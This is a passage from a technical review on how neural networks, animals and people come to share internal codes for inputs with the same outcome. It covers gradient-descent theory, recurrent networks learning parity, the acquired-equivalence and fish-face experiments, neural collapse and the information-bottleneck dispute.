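*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared the two kinds of learning in networks that turned continuous inputs into discrete answers. A network with 100 hidden units that started from small weights learned the same low-dimensional projection of the inputs as a network with four, and it discarded inputs that didn't matter for the answer. A lazy network, also with 100 hidden units, spread every input, relevant or not, across random and nearly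 perpendicular directions, so the difference between the two can't be due to width.

Whether codes merge also depends on the relative size of the weights in different layers. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a continuum between rich and lazy learning that depends on both relative and absolute scale. In the two-code theory, relative scale affects the sign of A_high. Large codes with a shallow readout make A_high positive, which keeps codes with the same target apart, while small codes with a steep readout make it negative, which lets the codes merge.

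Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, found a related effect on how hidden units specialise. Wang built networks that started with identical features and predictions and differed only in the relative scale of each unit's input and output weights. After training, the networks made the same predictions, but in one network all the units shared the learned feature, while in another the units had different roles.

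### Testing the theory in feedforward networks

Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on two inputs. Their standard network had 20 hidden layers of 500 units each. They also tried ten variants, including a convolutional network, a purely linear one and one with only two hidden layers. Once they fitted the two effective learning rates, the equations closely matched the measured distances between codes and between predictions in every network. To check whether these two constants could be adjusted to fit almost any smooth curve, they repeated the fit with four slightly altered sets of equations. The fitting error rose from 0.92 to between 2.99 and 16.61.

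In the XOR task, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) have the target 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have the target 1. This is a harder test because each input is closer to the two inputs with the other target than to the one that shares its target. The 20-layer network still merged the codes of both matching pairs when its starting weights were small, but it merged neither pair when they were large.

A network with a single hidden layer of 500 units merged only one of the two pairs, even with small starting weights. The theory assumes that the network is flexible enough to move codes freely, and a network with one hidden layer apparently isn't. This shallower network also merged less than the deeper one, whereas one would expect it to merge at least as much if merging were a response to scarce capacity.

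In another experiment, a five-layer network received images of a blurred spot, along with a signal specifying whether to report the spot's horizontal or vertical position. With large starting weights, the codes kept the square arrangement of the original positions. With small starting weights, the codes for each signal collapsed onto a line, so the irrelevant position no longer affected them. The two lines stayed separate even though inputs with different signals could have the same correct answer, and they joined only when the starting weights were even smaller. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the delay in merging to the larger distance between inputs with different signals.

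The theory describes two inputs at a time, and its predictions for a whole dataset can contradict each other. It can, for example, place A near B and B near C but A far from C. For a network trained on handwritten digits, van Rossem and Saxe used a correction that they call "somewhat arbitrary" to reduce such conflicts. The corrected predictions correlated at 0.70 with the measured distances among 100 images. Leaving out pairs of the same digit lowered the correlation to 0.51, so part of the agreement came from images of the same digit having similar codes.

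In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only for codes in the second half of the layers. With small starting weights, each layer brings the codes closer together, so the linear approximation is more accurate in later layers. The equations also assume plain gradient descent. When van Rossem and Saxe used Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, the equations described the course of training poorly but still predicted the final arrangement of codes well.

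### Learning parity from short sequences

The clearest demonstration of merging comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the same weights combine the previous code with the new symbol to produce the next code. If two sequences share a code, they still share one after the same symbols are added to both, so one merger leads to many others. For example, if the sequences 0 and 11 have merged, then 01 and 111 must share a code too.

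Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network on the streaming parity task. The network must output 0 if a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, and 1 if the number is odd. A perfect solution needs only two codes, one for each of the task's predictive states. The network had 100 rectified linear hidden units, far more than it needed, and trained on all 2,046 sequences of up to 10 symbols. The weights started small, and training used squared error with no penalty on weight size.

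Van Rossem and Saxe counted two codes as one state if they were closer than 1% of the overall standard deviation. At the start, small random weights gave many sequences nearly the same code, so there were few states. The number of states then grew until they formed a complete tree, with a separate branch for every training sequence. The network therefore had enough capacity to keep all its training sequences apart. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led to a state that already existed.

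The error on longer sequences then dropped suddenly at all lengths. The network answered correctly even on sequences of 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on. Its final set of states was finite, so further symbols could only move it among those states.

Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between codes never fell during training, so a general shrinking of all the codes does not explain the drop in the number of states. Such shrinking could have lowered the number because the threshold for counting two codes as one stayed fixed. The mergers were also selective, since all 103,460 pairs of sequences that merged agreed on every possible future output.

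For parity, this last result is weaker than it sounds, because two sequences with the same correct output now will also have the same correct output after any continuation. The task therefore can't show whether a merger depends on the present target or on future ones. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments and report similar results on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states, where two sequences can have the same correct output now but different ones later.

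### When sequences merge

In the recurrent version of the theory, A_low averages the squared difference between targets over every continuation in the training data. It is zero only if two sequences have the same target after each of them. A merger also requires A_high to be negative, so the readout must start steep compared with the distance between the codes. Van Rossem and Saxe reduce this to an approximate condition:

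C < N × G^(n−m)

N is the number of continuations that follow both sequences in the training data. G is the average factor by which the untrained network multiplies distances between codes at each step, which is below 1 when the weights start small. The length of the shorter sequence is m, and the length of the shortest continuation is n. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. In the parity data, n is zero because the network must also produce an output when nothing follows the sequence.

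More training data raises N, and smaller starting weights lower G, so both make mergers more likely. Longer sequences also merge more easily, because every extra step brings their codes closer together before training. Each extra symbol also roughly halves the number of continuations in the training data, which makes merging harder. This matters less when G is small, and length helps only when G is below about a half. If G is 0.1, the right-hand side is 255,000 for two sequences of length 3 and 700 million for two of length 8.

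Experiments matched the predicted pattern. Van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the starting weights and the amount of training data, and the network fitted its training sequences in every run. With large weights or little data, the network kept its complete tree of states and did no better than guessing on sequences of 100 symbols. With small enough weights and enough data, accuracy jumped from 50% to 100%. The networks that merged states had the same architecture as those that didn't, and no tighter limit on capacity, so the difference came from training.

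*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) reports a similar dependence on training in linear recurrent networks with enough hidden units to store a whole training sequence. Two such networks can fit the training data perfectly, giving the same responses at every length seen in training, and still differ arbitrarily on longer sequences. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected which of these fits gradient descent reached. Above a threshold, larger learning rates led to worse performance on long sequences. Kamber and Parhi didn't measure mergers, but their result also shows that a network's size and training data don't fully determine what it learns about longer sequences.

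### Why codes separate first, and why some never merge

The basic theory predicts that the distance between the codes for two inputs with the same target only shrinks, so it doesn't explain why the network builds a tree before it merges states. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore derived a second version, with nine variables, in which the two codes can move at different speeds. If both move in the same direction and one is faster, the gap between them first widens and then closes.

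In a recurrent network, codes move at different speeds. The network applies the same weights eight times to a sequence of eight symbols but only twice to a sequence of two, so a small change to those weights tends to move the longer sequence's code more. Consistent with this explanation, pairs with very different lengths were more likely to move apart before they merged. Pairs that first separated and then merged accounted for the entire fall in the number of states.

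Many pairs that agreed on every future output never merged. Short sequences often stayed separate, as the condition predicts, but so did some pairs that were long enough to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the codes of these pairs may never have come close enough to interact. The trained network therefore had far more than the two states it needed. A standard simplification procedure, which combines states that no future input can distinguish, reduced them to two.

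Gradient descent therefore found a sufficient code but not the minimal one. To handle sequences of any length, the network only had to merge enough states to make their number finite. Once the training error was zero, merging the remaining duplicates could not reduce it further, so training left them in place.

### Where merging depends on the architecture

Van Rossem and Saxe describe their theory as independent of architecture. They found similar results for parity when they replaced rectified linear units with the smooth tanh function, and noisier ones when they added a sudden jump to the readout. But the theory assumes a network that can behave like any smooth function, which some widely used recurrent designs can't do.

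In an affine recurrent network, the next code is a matrix times the previous code, plus a vector. The matrix and vector may depend on the incoming symbol but not on the previous code. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that such a network can't correct certain errors once it represents the states of a task exactly. In the parity task, for example, reading 11 must return the "even" and "odd" codes to where they started. An affine update that leaves two points in place also leaves every point on the line through them in place. A code that has slipped a tenth of the way from "even" towards "odd" will therefore still be there after the network reads 11.

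If the codes of two "even" sequences differ along this line, they can't come together as the network reads more symbols, and new errors add up. A tanh update can pull nearby codes towards "even" or "odd" while keeping the two apart. Chung and colleagues trained several designs on sequences of up to 60 symbols. Their tanh network stayed at least 90% accurate up to 1,000 symbols, the longest they tested, on parity and two harder tasks. A two-layer linear network reached only 100 symbols on parity. Some affine designs reached 1,000 on parity, so their errors can build up slowly enough not to matter at these lengths.

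Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are a less certain case. At each position, a mechanism called attention computes how much information to take from the other positions, whereas a recurrent network passes a single code from one symbol to the next. Two inputs that produce the same code at some point in a transformer may therefore have different codes after further symbols, so a merger doesn't spread as it does in a recurrent network.

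Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer to subtract numbers modulo 96, so results wrap around as on a clock. Many pairs of numbers have the same answer, so a minimal code would merge them. The number of distinct attention patterns first rose and then fell, much like the number of states in the recurrent network, but the hidden-layer codes did not clearly merge. In an addition version of the task, the number of distinct hidden-layer codes kept rising throughout training.

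These counts depend heavily on how close two codes must be to count as one. Van Rossem and Saxe set the threshold at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. They found that with a much larger threshold all the codes counted as one state, and with a much smaller one each code counted as its own. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the hidden-layer codes stayed fully separate, but it does show that a network can learn which inputs share an answer without an obvious merger in the layer where one would look for it.

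## Do animals and people merge stimuli with shared outcomes?

Researchers can read a trained network's codes directly, but they usually have to infer an animal's or a person's codes from behaviour. The main behavioural evidence for shared codes is an effect called acquired equivalence. After two dissimilar stimuli have led to the same outcome, what an animal or person newly learns about one tends to carry over to the other.

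*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which pigeons learned to choose a circle after seeing either a red light or a vertical line, and a dot after seeing either a green light or a horizontal line. They then learned to choose a new stimulus, such as a blue light, after the red light. The pigeons tended to choose the new stimulus after the vertical line too, although they had never seen the line and the new stimulus together. The red light and the vertical line may have come to have similar codes, or the pigeons may have kept two separate codes and connected the line to the new stimulus through a memory of the circle.

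### The fish-face test

Myers, Shohamy and colleagues (2003), in *Dissociating Hippocampal versus Basal Ganglia Contributions to Learning and Transfer*, used a version for people that is now known as the fish-face test. On each trial, a cartoon face and two coloured fish appear on a screen, and the participant chooses the fish that goes with the face. Braunitzer, Őze and colleagues (2017), in *The development of acquired equivalence from childhood to adulthood*, give an example:

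| Face | Taught first | Taught later | Tested without teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy | Green | Yellow | |
| Woman | Green | | Yellow? |
| Girl | Red | Blue | |
| Man | Red | | Blue? |

The boy and the woman are co-predicting inputs, like A and B in the four-input example. Training introduces one pairing at a time, with feedback after every choice, and moves on only after a run of correct answers. The test then has 48 trials without feedback. In 36 of them, participants are tested again on the six taught pairings, and in the other 12 they choose which of the two later fish goes with the woman or the man. Participants are never taught that the woman goes with the yellow fish, so choosing it shows that they have extended to her what they learned about the boy.

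Myers and colleagues counted four or fewer errors in the 12 new trials as a pass. Of 20 healthy people who had learned all the pairings, 17 passed. Someone guessing on every trial would pass about 19% of the time.

Braunitzer and colleagues gave the test to 265 healthy people aged 3 to 52. Children under 7 chose the unexpected fish for 40% of the new pairings, not far from guessing. The age groups between 7 and 49 averaged between 14% and 27%. People in their twenties made errors on 24% of the new pairings but only 4% of the taught ones, so many people who remember what they learned still don't transfer it reliably.

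Participants who misremembered more of the taught pairings also made more errors on the new ones. This could be because people work out the new answers from remembered pairings, or because the codes of two faces become similar only when a person has learned their outcomes well.

### A network with a narrow hidden layer

Gluck and Myers (1992), in *Hippocampal-System Function in Stimulus Representation and Generalization*, proposed that acquired similarity depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, and the areas around it. Their model has two networks and works as follows:

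1. The inputs record which cues are present, including background cues such as the sights and sounds of the experimental chamber.
2. The first network, which represents the hippocampal region, passes these inputs through a narrow hidden layer.
3. From the resulting code, it has to reconstruct the inputs and also predict the outcome, such as a puff of air to the eye. Backpropagation adjusts both layers of weights.
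4. The second network, which represents the cerebral cortex or the cerebellum, receives the same inputs. It learns to produce a recombined version of the first network's codes in its own hidden layer, and it learns a readout that turns them into a response.

The second network can't learn useful codes on its own, because its learning rule needs a target for each layer it trains. The first network supplies the target for the hidden layer.

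*Integrating Behavioral and Physiological Models of Hippocampal Function* (Gluck and Myers, 1997) describes two effects of this training. Predictive differentiation makes the codes for stimuli less similar when the stimuli predict different events, and redundancy compression makes the codes more similar when the stimuli predict similar events or reliably occur together. The model merges stimuli for a different reason in each of these last two cases.

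When two cues always occur together, a single hidden direction is enough to reconstruct both, so a narrow layer can save capacity by combining them. The model can therefore reproduce sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first experiences two cues together without any reward. One cue alone then leads to a reward, and the animal later responds to the other cue too, though less strongly.

This can't explain acquired equivalence between the boy and the woman, who never appear together. Reconstructing the input favours keeping their codes apart, because the network has to show which face was present. Having to predict the outcome through a layer too narrow to preserve everything favours merging them.

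A linear version of the four-input example makes this clear. Suppose the network has two hidden units and six outputs, four to reconstruct the input and two to predict the outcome. The table gives the squared errors, added up over the four inputs, for two ways of merging them with the best possible readout:

| Inputs that share a code | Reconstruction error | Outcome error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
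| A with B, and C with D | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A with C, and B with D | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The first arrangement has the lowest total error possible with two hidden units. If the network only had to reconstruct its inputs, the two arrangements would be equally good, so merging A with B is better only because the network must also predict the outcome.

With four hidden units, the network can get all six outputs right, but only if A and B have different codes. In the smallest-weight exact fit, A's code is about 1.41 from B's and 1.65 from C's, so sharing an outcome brings A and B only slightly closer together. Width therefore matters much more here than in the networks of the previous sections, which could merge A and B even with spare hidden units because they only had to predict the outcome. Gluck and Myers say that this network may be only one of many ways to implement their theory.

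### Damage to the hippocampus

To simulate hippocampal damage, Gluck and Myers remove the first network. The second network's input weights then stay fixed, but its readout can still learn that the boy and the woman both go with the green fish, as long as their codes are distinct enough from those of the other faces. However, the two codes don't become more similar, so learning that the boy also goes with the yellow fish has little effect on the prediction for the woman. The model therefore predicts normal learning of the original pairings and poor transfer to new ones.

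Myers and colleagues tested this prediction on older people whose brain scans showed mild to moderate shrinkage of the hippocampus. They also tested people with Parkinson's disease, which impairs the basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in learning from feedback. They expected the Parkinson's patients to learn slowly but transfer well.

| Group | Learned all six pairings | Passed the transfer test |
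|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 20 of 24 | 17 of 20 |
| Hippocampal shrinkage | 10 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Parkinson's disease | 8 of 12 | 6 of 7 |

The last figure leaves out one patient who had learned the pairings but made many errors on them during the test. The people with hippocampal shrinkage made about as many training errors as the controls, while those with Parkinson's disease made more. All three groups remembered the taught pairings about equally well.

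Both predictions held, but the groups were small, and the difference in transfer errors between the two patient groups fell just short of statistical significance. The people with hippocampal shrinkage were also older than the others. Myers and colleagues doubt that general mental decline explains this group's poor transfer. An earlier study found the opposite pattern in older people with cognitive decline, who learned the pairings poorly but transferred normally.

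In *Cortico-hippocampal interaction and adaptive stimulus representation*, Gluck, Myers and Meeter (2005) report a similar result with coloured shapes. Participants learned, for example, to choose a black mushroom over a black frame, and then had to choose between a green mushroom and a green frame. Older people without hippocampal shrinkage made few errors on the new choices. Those with shrinkage took about as long to learn the new choices as the original ones.

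These findings are evidence that the hippocampus contributes to transfer, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing codes, because it also helps people remember facts and events. Someone with a damaged hippocampus might remember each taught pairing but struggle to combine two of them.

Later versions of the model are meant to show how real brain circuits could do this. Gluck and colleagues describe models of the entorhinal cortex, part of the hippocampal region, and of the nerve fibres that supply the hippocampus with acetylcholine. They were also trying to reconcile the model's gradual learning with the hippocampus's ability to form a memory from a single event.

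### Paying for complex codes

In Gluck and Myers's model, codes merge because the hidden layer is narrow. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, put a price on complexity instead. Their learner tries to maximise

expected reward − λ I(S;Z)

where S is the stimulus, Z is its code and λ is the price of each bit that the code carries about the stimulus. The penalty is the same as in the information bottleneck, but reward takes the place of information about the outcome.

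In the four-input example, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each bit carries a penalty of λ. Four separate codes score 1 − 2λ, merging A with B and C with D scores 1 − λ, and a single code for all four inputs scores 0.5. If each input's code is fixed, merging the matching pairs is best when 0 < λ < 0.5. When λ = 0, separate codes score as well as merged pairs, so reward alone gives no reason to merge. Once A and B share a code, new learning about A carries over to B.

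Fang and Sims tested the idea in two experiments on human generalisation. Models that included the penalty on complexity generalised about as well as people did, while traditional reinforcement learning models, which only maximise reward, generalised less well. A preference for simple codes is therefore enough to produce human-like generalisation. The experiments don't show that people have this preference, since codes can also merge without the penalty, as they did in van Rossem and Saxe's networks.

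Animals and people don't always take advantage of a shared outcome, even when doing so would speed up learning. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* reports minimal generalisation in a task that required choices based on smells. It also describes two benefits of sharing codes, using the example of two cafeterias that turn out to have the same caterer. A shared code makes the learning problem simpler, and a good salad in one cafeteria is immediately a reason to try the other.

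### Working out the answer at test

A person could also pass the fish-face test without any change to the codes for the faces. When asked about the woman, they might recall that she and the boy both go with the green fish and that the boy also goes with the yellow fish, then infer that she goes with the yellow fish too. If the codes have already merged, the new answer should be available on the first test trial and take no longer than a taught one. If people instead combine recalled pairings, the new answer should take longer, and they might get better at it during the test.

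*Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* (Houser, Krantz and Zeithamova, 2024) reviews conflicting evidence on this point. In Shohamy and Wagner's 2008 experiment, people gave the expected answer to 81% of untaught questions, and those who transferred most answered them almost as quickly as taught ones. De Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova closely followed the same procedure in 2023, but their participants gave the expected answer to only about 55% of untaught questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Even the people who transferred most were slower on the untaught questions, and participants were largely aware that they were making new judgments.

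Houser and colleagues suspected that a detail of the training might explain the disagreement. They taught 107 students which of two scenes each of 16 faces preferred. For one group, the wrong scene for a given question was always the same, so each face appeared equally often with the right scene and the wrong one, and only feedback could show which was right. For the other group, the wrong scene kept changing, so participants could also learn from which scene appeared most often with each face.

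With a fixed wrong scene, transfer stayed at about chance throughout the test. With changing wrong scenes, transfer was barely above chance at first and rose as the questions were repeated, although there was no feedback. Both groups took longer to answer untaught questions. These results don't fit the idea that the codes had fully merged during training.

The rise during the test is not clear evidence of inference either, because participants in the second group could learn from the test questions. The expected scene kept appearing with the face while the alternatives changed. The experiment does show that co-occurrence can increase what looks like transfer based on a shared outcome. The original fish-face test avoids this problem by using the two sets of fish as each other's wrong answers.

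Many of Houser and colleagues' participants learned the taught pairings poorly, and 23 did no better than chance during training. A shared outcome can hardly merge two stimuli's codes in someone who hasn't learned it. But poor learning doesn't fully explain the transfer results, because in the group with fixed wrong scenes, the 19 people who answered at least 80% of the taught questions correctly at test still averaged no better than chance on transfer.

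A third possibility is that people retrieve the shared outcome while learning something new. In *Acquired Equivalence and Distinctiveness in Human Discrimination Learning* (Hall, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), people learned to associate geometrical figures with colours or verbal labels, and then learned to make one of two movements in response to each figure. They did better when figures that shared a colour or label also required the same movement. Later, the colours and labels could themselves trigger the movements, even though they had not signalled those movements in training. This suggests that each figure brought its colour or label to mind during the second stage, and that the colour or label then became linked to the movement. Another figure with the same colour or label could trigger the movement through this link, without needing similar codes or inference at test.

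Physical resemblance can also produce transfer. In *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm* (2021), people gave the expected answer 73% of the time when the two faces shared a "parent" face and therefore looked alike, and 44% of the time when they didn't. Faces that look alike probably have similar codes before training, so the higher rate doesn't show that the shared outcome made their codes more similar.

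### Reversal learning in rats

Honey and Ward-Robinson designed an experiment with rats that rules out the simplest retrieval explanation. Robinson and Owens (2013), in *Diminished acquired equivalence yet good discrimination performance in older participants*, describe its method. The rats learned when to expect food in four differently decorated boxes:

| | Boxes 1 and 2 | Boxes 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
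| Tone | Food | No food |
| Clicker | No food | Food |

Each box and each sound led to food half the time, so remembering that box 1 led to food can't connect it to box 2 rather than to box 3 or 4. Boxes 1 and 2 are equivalent only in which sounds lead to food there.

The experimenters then reversed the rules in all four boxes for one group, so boxes 1 and 2 still matched. For the other group, they reversed the rules in only one box of each pair, so the original pairs no longer matched. The first group had twice as many changes to learn but learned them faster. Similar codes for boxes 1 and 2 would explain this, because what a rat relearned in box 1 would carry over to box 2. That would help if both boxes had changed and cause errors if only one had. Theories that give every combination of box and sound its own code don't predict this result.

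Robinson and Owens ran a similar test with people, who learned whether four fictional characters liked tennis and hockey. Sixteen students showed the same pattern, but the benefit of a complete reversal was statistically reliable on only one trial. Fifteen older people showed no benefit. People might also find a complete reversal easier because they can notice that every answer has flipped, which wouldn't require shared codes.

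A second experiment avoided reversals. New participants learned the characters' opinions of four sports. In one condition, the characters formed two pairs with identical tastes, and in the other, no two characters had the same tastes. Students learned faster with matching pairs, while older people learned the task but didn't benefit from the matches. A student could still have noticed that Alice and Charlotte always agreed and used that as a rule.

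Honey and colleagues explain such results with a network that doesn't need a narrow hidden layer. "Alice" and "tennis" together activate several hidden units, and the most active one suppresses the rest. If the answer is "like", that unit becomes linked to the "like" output. When Charlotte also likes tennis, feedback from the output strengthens the same hidden unit, so "Charlotte" and "tennis" become linked to it too. Without this feedback, the network can still learn every answer by using a different hidden unit for each combination, but it shows no acquired equivalence. Robinson and Owens suggest that this feedback may be weaker in older people.

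Behaviour can therefore show whether new learning carries over, how quickly, and whether it depends on more than a shared association with food. It can't easily show why codes became similar, because a narrow layer, a penalty on complexity and feedback from the outcome can all produce the same transfer. Transfer also doesn't show that codes have merged completely. People who choose the yellow fish for the woman can still tell her from the boy, so at least some of their codes for the two faces must differ. Acquired equivalence is therefore evidence of sharing, but the codes may or may not have merged in some part of the brain.

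### Looking for shared codes in the brain

Researchers can compare codes more directly by recording brain activity. Gluck and Myers cite a study in which monkeys learned pairs of images, and neurons in the temporal cortex came to respond similarly to the two images in a pair. In another study, neurons that at first responded equally to two stimuli came to respond differently as the monkeys learned to tell them apart. Neither study tests whether a shared outcome alone makes codes more similar, because the first used images that went together and the second used stimuli with different outcomes.

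*Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* (2015) used brain imaging to study people who learned overlapping pairs of items, such as A with B and then B with C. The codes of related items became more similar when people learned all the first pairs before starting the second set, but not when the two sets were mixed. The study suggests that people are more likely to recall the first pair while learning the second if they already know the first well. This might help explain why the fish-face test, which teaches the shared fish before introducing the new ones, produces more transfer than Houser and colleagues' experiment, which mixed all the pairings from the start.

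The imaging results also differed within the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Overlapping memories had similar codes towards the back of this area and separate codes at the very front.

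## Do trained classifiers and language models merge inputs with the same outcome?

In trained image classifiers, the codes of images with the same label come together. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho kept training classifiers that already labelled all their training images correctly. As training continued, the last-layer codes of each class gathered more and more tightly around a single point. They named this effect neural collapse.

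### Neural collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, describe neural collapse as four changes in the last layer that develop together:

- NC1: the codes of each class concentrate at their average, the class mean.
- NC2: the class means spread out until they are all equally far from one another.
- NC3: the readout weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the network always picks the class whose mean is nearest to the code.

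Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, measure NC1 as a ratio:

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_B)

Tr(Σ_W) is the average squared distance between a code and its class mean, and Tr(Σ_B) is the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean. In the four-input example, suppose the codes for A and B are a distance g apart, the codes for C and D are also g apart, and the two class means are m apart. NC1 is then g²/m², which is zero if the matching codes have merged.

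Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units each and measured this ratio, NC1, with a closely related formula. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 1.25 to 0.004 for handwritten digits and from 48 to 0.0013 for photographs in 100 classes.

A readout needs at most ten dimensions to separate ten classes, so a shortage of width can't explain this. Weight size might explain it, because training included weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the linear example, the exact fit with the smallest weights merged A with B.

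### Collapse after the training error reaches zero

Weight decay also affects when the codes come together. Sakamoto and Sato studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times the usual size.

The network soon separated its training images by class, but the codes of new images in the same class were still widely scattered, and it misclassified many of them. By step 100,000, the training codes had collapsed to nearly one point per class, the codes of new images had also moved closer together, and accuracy on new images had reached 88%. Variation within classes fell when accuracy on new images rose, not when the network fitted its training set. With stronger weight decay, the fall in variation and the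 rise in accuracy both happened sooner.

For networks with smooth units and layers that narrow towards the output, Sakamoto and Sato also proved that the number of training steps that guarantees a small training error doesn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, λ. The number that guarantees a small variation within classes is proportional to 1/λ.

The two-code theory of gradient descent has no weight decay, so the starting imbalance between the encoder and the readout stays constant and can permanently keep inputs with the same outcome from sharing a code. In a linear network, weight decay shrinks this imbalance exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. With weight decay, a network can therefore start in the lazy regime, fit its data with scattered codes and merge them much later.

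Collapse is less strongly linked to accuracy on new images than to weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato proved that tighter classes lower an upper bound on the error, but the error can be well below that bound. Codes of training images can also be tighter than codes of new ones, although the possible difference shrinks with more training images.

### When a small ratio doesn't mean one code

NC1 compares two distances, so it can fall while both of them grow:

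| | Distance between A and B | Distance between class means | NC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Later | 1 | 20 | 0.0025 |

A and B are now twice as far apart, yet NC1 is a hundred times smaller. Whether they are closer to merging depends on the errors made in reading their codes. A and B are easier to tell apart if those errors have a fixed size, but harder if the errors grow with the codes, as rounding errors do in the number format most neural networks use.

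Codes often grow during training. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, rewards confidence as well as accuracy. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower this loss further by making its weights larger. Without weight decay, the weights can grow forever.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) proves that, in this case, all codes from one class end up pointing in the same direction, though their lengths can differ. The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and starts from small weights. The proof assumes that inputs from the same class point in broadly similar directions and inputs from different classes in broadly opposite ones.

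For example, A might have the code (1, 0) and B the code (1.5, 0). When the weights have grown enough to turn A's code into (10, 0), B's is (15, 0), and the distance between them has grown from 0.5 to 5. The readout assigns both the same outcome, with higher confidence for B. The codes still differ in length, and NC1 levels off above zero. A later layer that rescaled every code to the same length would merge them completely.

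Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that another measure of difference within a class grows during collapse. They split each class's images into two random halves, calculated how strongly every pair of hidden units was correlated across each half, and summarised the correlations as a network of links between units. By the end of training, the average difference between the halves was 81 times its initial value for handwritten digits and 242 times for pictures of clothing, while NC1 had fallen almost to zero.

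They call this a rise in within-class variability, but the codes may not have moved apart. A correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation. Two units that vary together by 0.001 from image to image have the same correlation as two that vary together by 1. The pattern of correlations can therefore become less stable even as the codes converge.

Part of the effect came from units that were silent for every image in a class, which leaves the correlation undefined. After Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto removed the units that were silent for many classes, the increases were still 63-fold and 217-fold. They tested only rectified linear units and used one random split per training run, so it isn't clear how general the effect is. If the effect holds up, small differences remain within each class, and their pattern varies between samples of images.

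### The dispute over compression

Another way to look for merging is to measure how many bits a layer carries about its input. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that training has two phases. In the fitting phase, a layer gains information about both the input and the label. In the longer compression phase, it loses information about the input while keeping the information that helps predict the label. They suggested that compression is why deep networks do well on new data.

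*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) challenged this account. The true information is generally infinite in noiseless networks like these. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins, which were not part of the network, and recorded only which bin its value fell in.

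Their units used the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit receives an input of either 1 or 2. With a weight of 1, its activity is about 0.76 for the first input and 0.96 for the second, which fall in different bins. With a weight of 5, both activities are above 0.999 and fall in the same bin. The weights of such a network usually grow during training, so the measured information eventually drops, even though the exact activities for the two inputs still differ.

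Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reproduced the original result with tanh units, then switched to rectified linear units, whose output has no upper limit. With these units, the measured information about the input rose throughout training. Compression also didn't predict performance on new data, since some networks did well without compressing and others compressed without doing well. Training on all the data at once produced about as much compression as training on small batches, whose randomness Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as the cause.

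One of their experiments is closer to the case of A and B. They gave a network some inputs that mattered for the task and some that didn't. As the network learned the task, its hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs, even while its total information about the input rose. There was no separate compression phase. Measuring total information can therefore fail to show that a network is merging inputs with the same outcome.

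Later studies measured information differently. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the network's activity and also found compression in networks without saturating units, in amounts that varied with the type of unit. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues had set the bins for rectified linear units using the largest activity reached during training. Activity early in training was small and could fill only a few of those bins, which alone would make the measured information rise as activity grew.

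*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided having to choose bins by training networks whose units have low precision, so the information is finite and can be computed exactly. Both phases appeared in the output layer, which turns scores into probabilities. Networks with many units per layer lost no information, even at low precision. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy relate the apparent compression to codes forming clusters.

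Sakamoto and Sato make the connection with clusters exact. They imagine adding a little random noise to each code, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the longest code. The extra information that the code carries about the image, beyond its label, is then at most

V / (2σ²)

where V is the average squared distance from a code to its class mean, after dividing all codes by the longest length. The result is in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. With V = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, for instance, the limit is 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits. As a class collapses, V approaches zero and the extra information must disappear. In the digit experiment, estimates of this information fell late in training, along with V. Some of the estimates were negative, which true information can't be, but a second measure of dependence showed the same trend.

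Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large a difference between codes must be to count. In the table above, A and B would become easier to distinguish if measured with fixed bins, but harder if measured with noise that grows with the codes. Both results would correctly describe the same codes, so any claim that a network "compresses" its inputs needs to include the precision with which the codes are read.

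### Predictive states in language models

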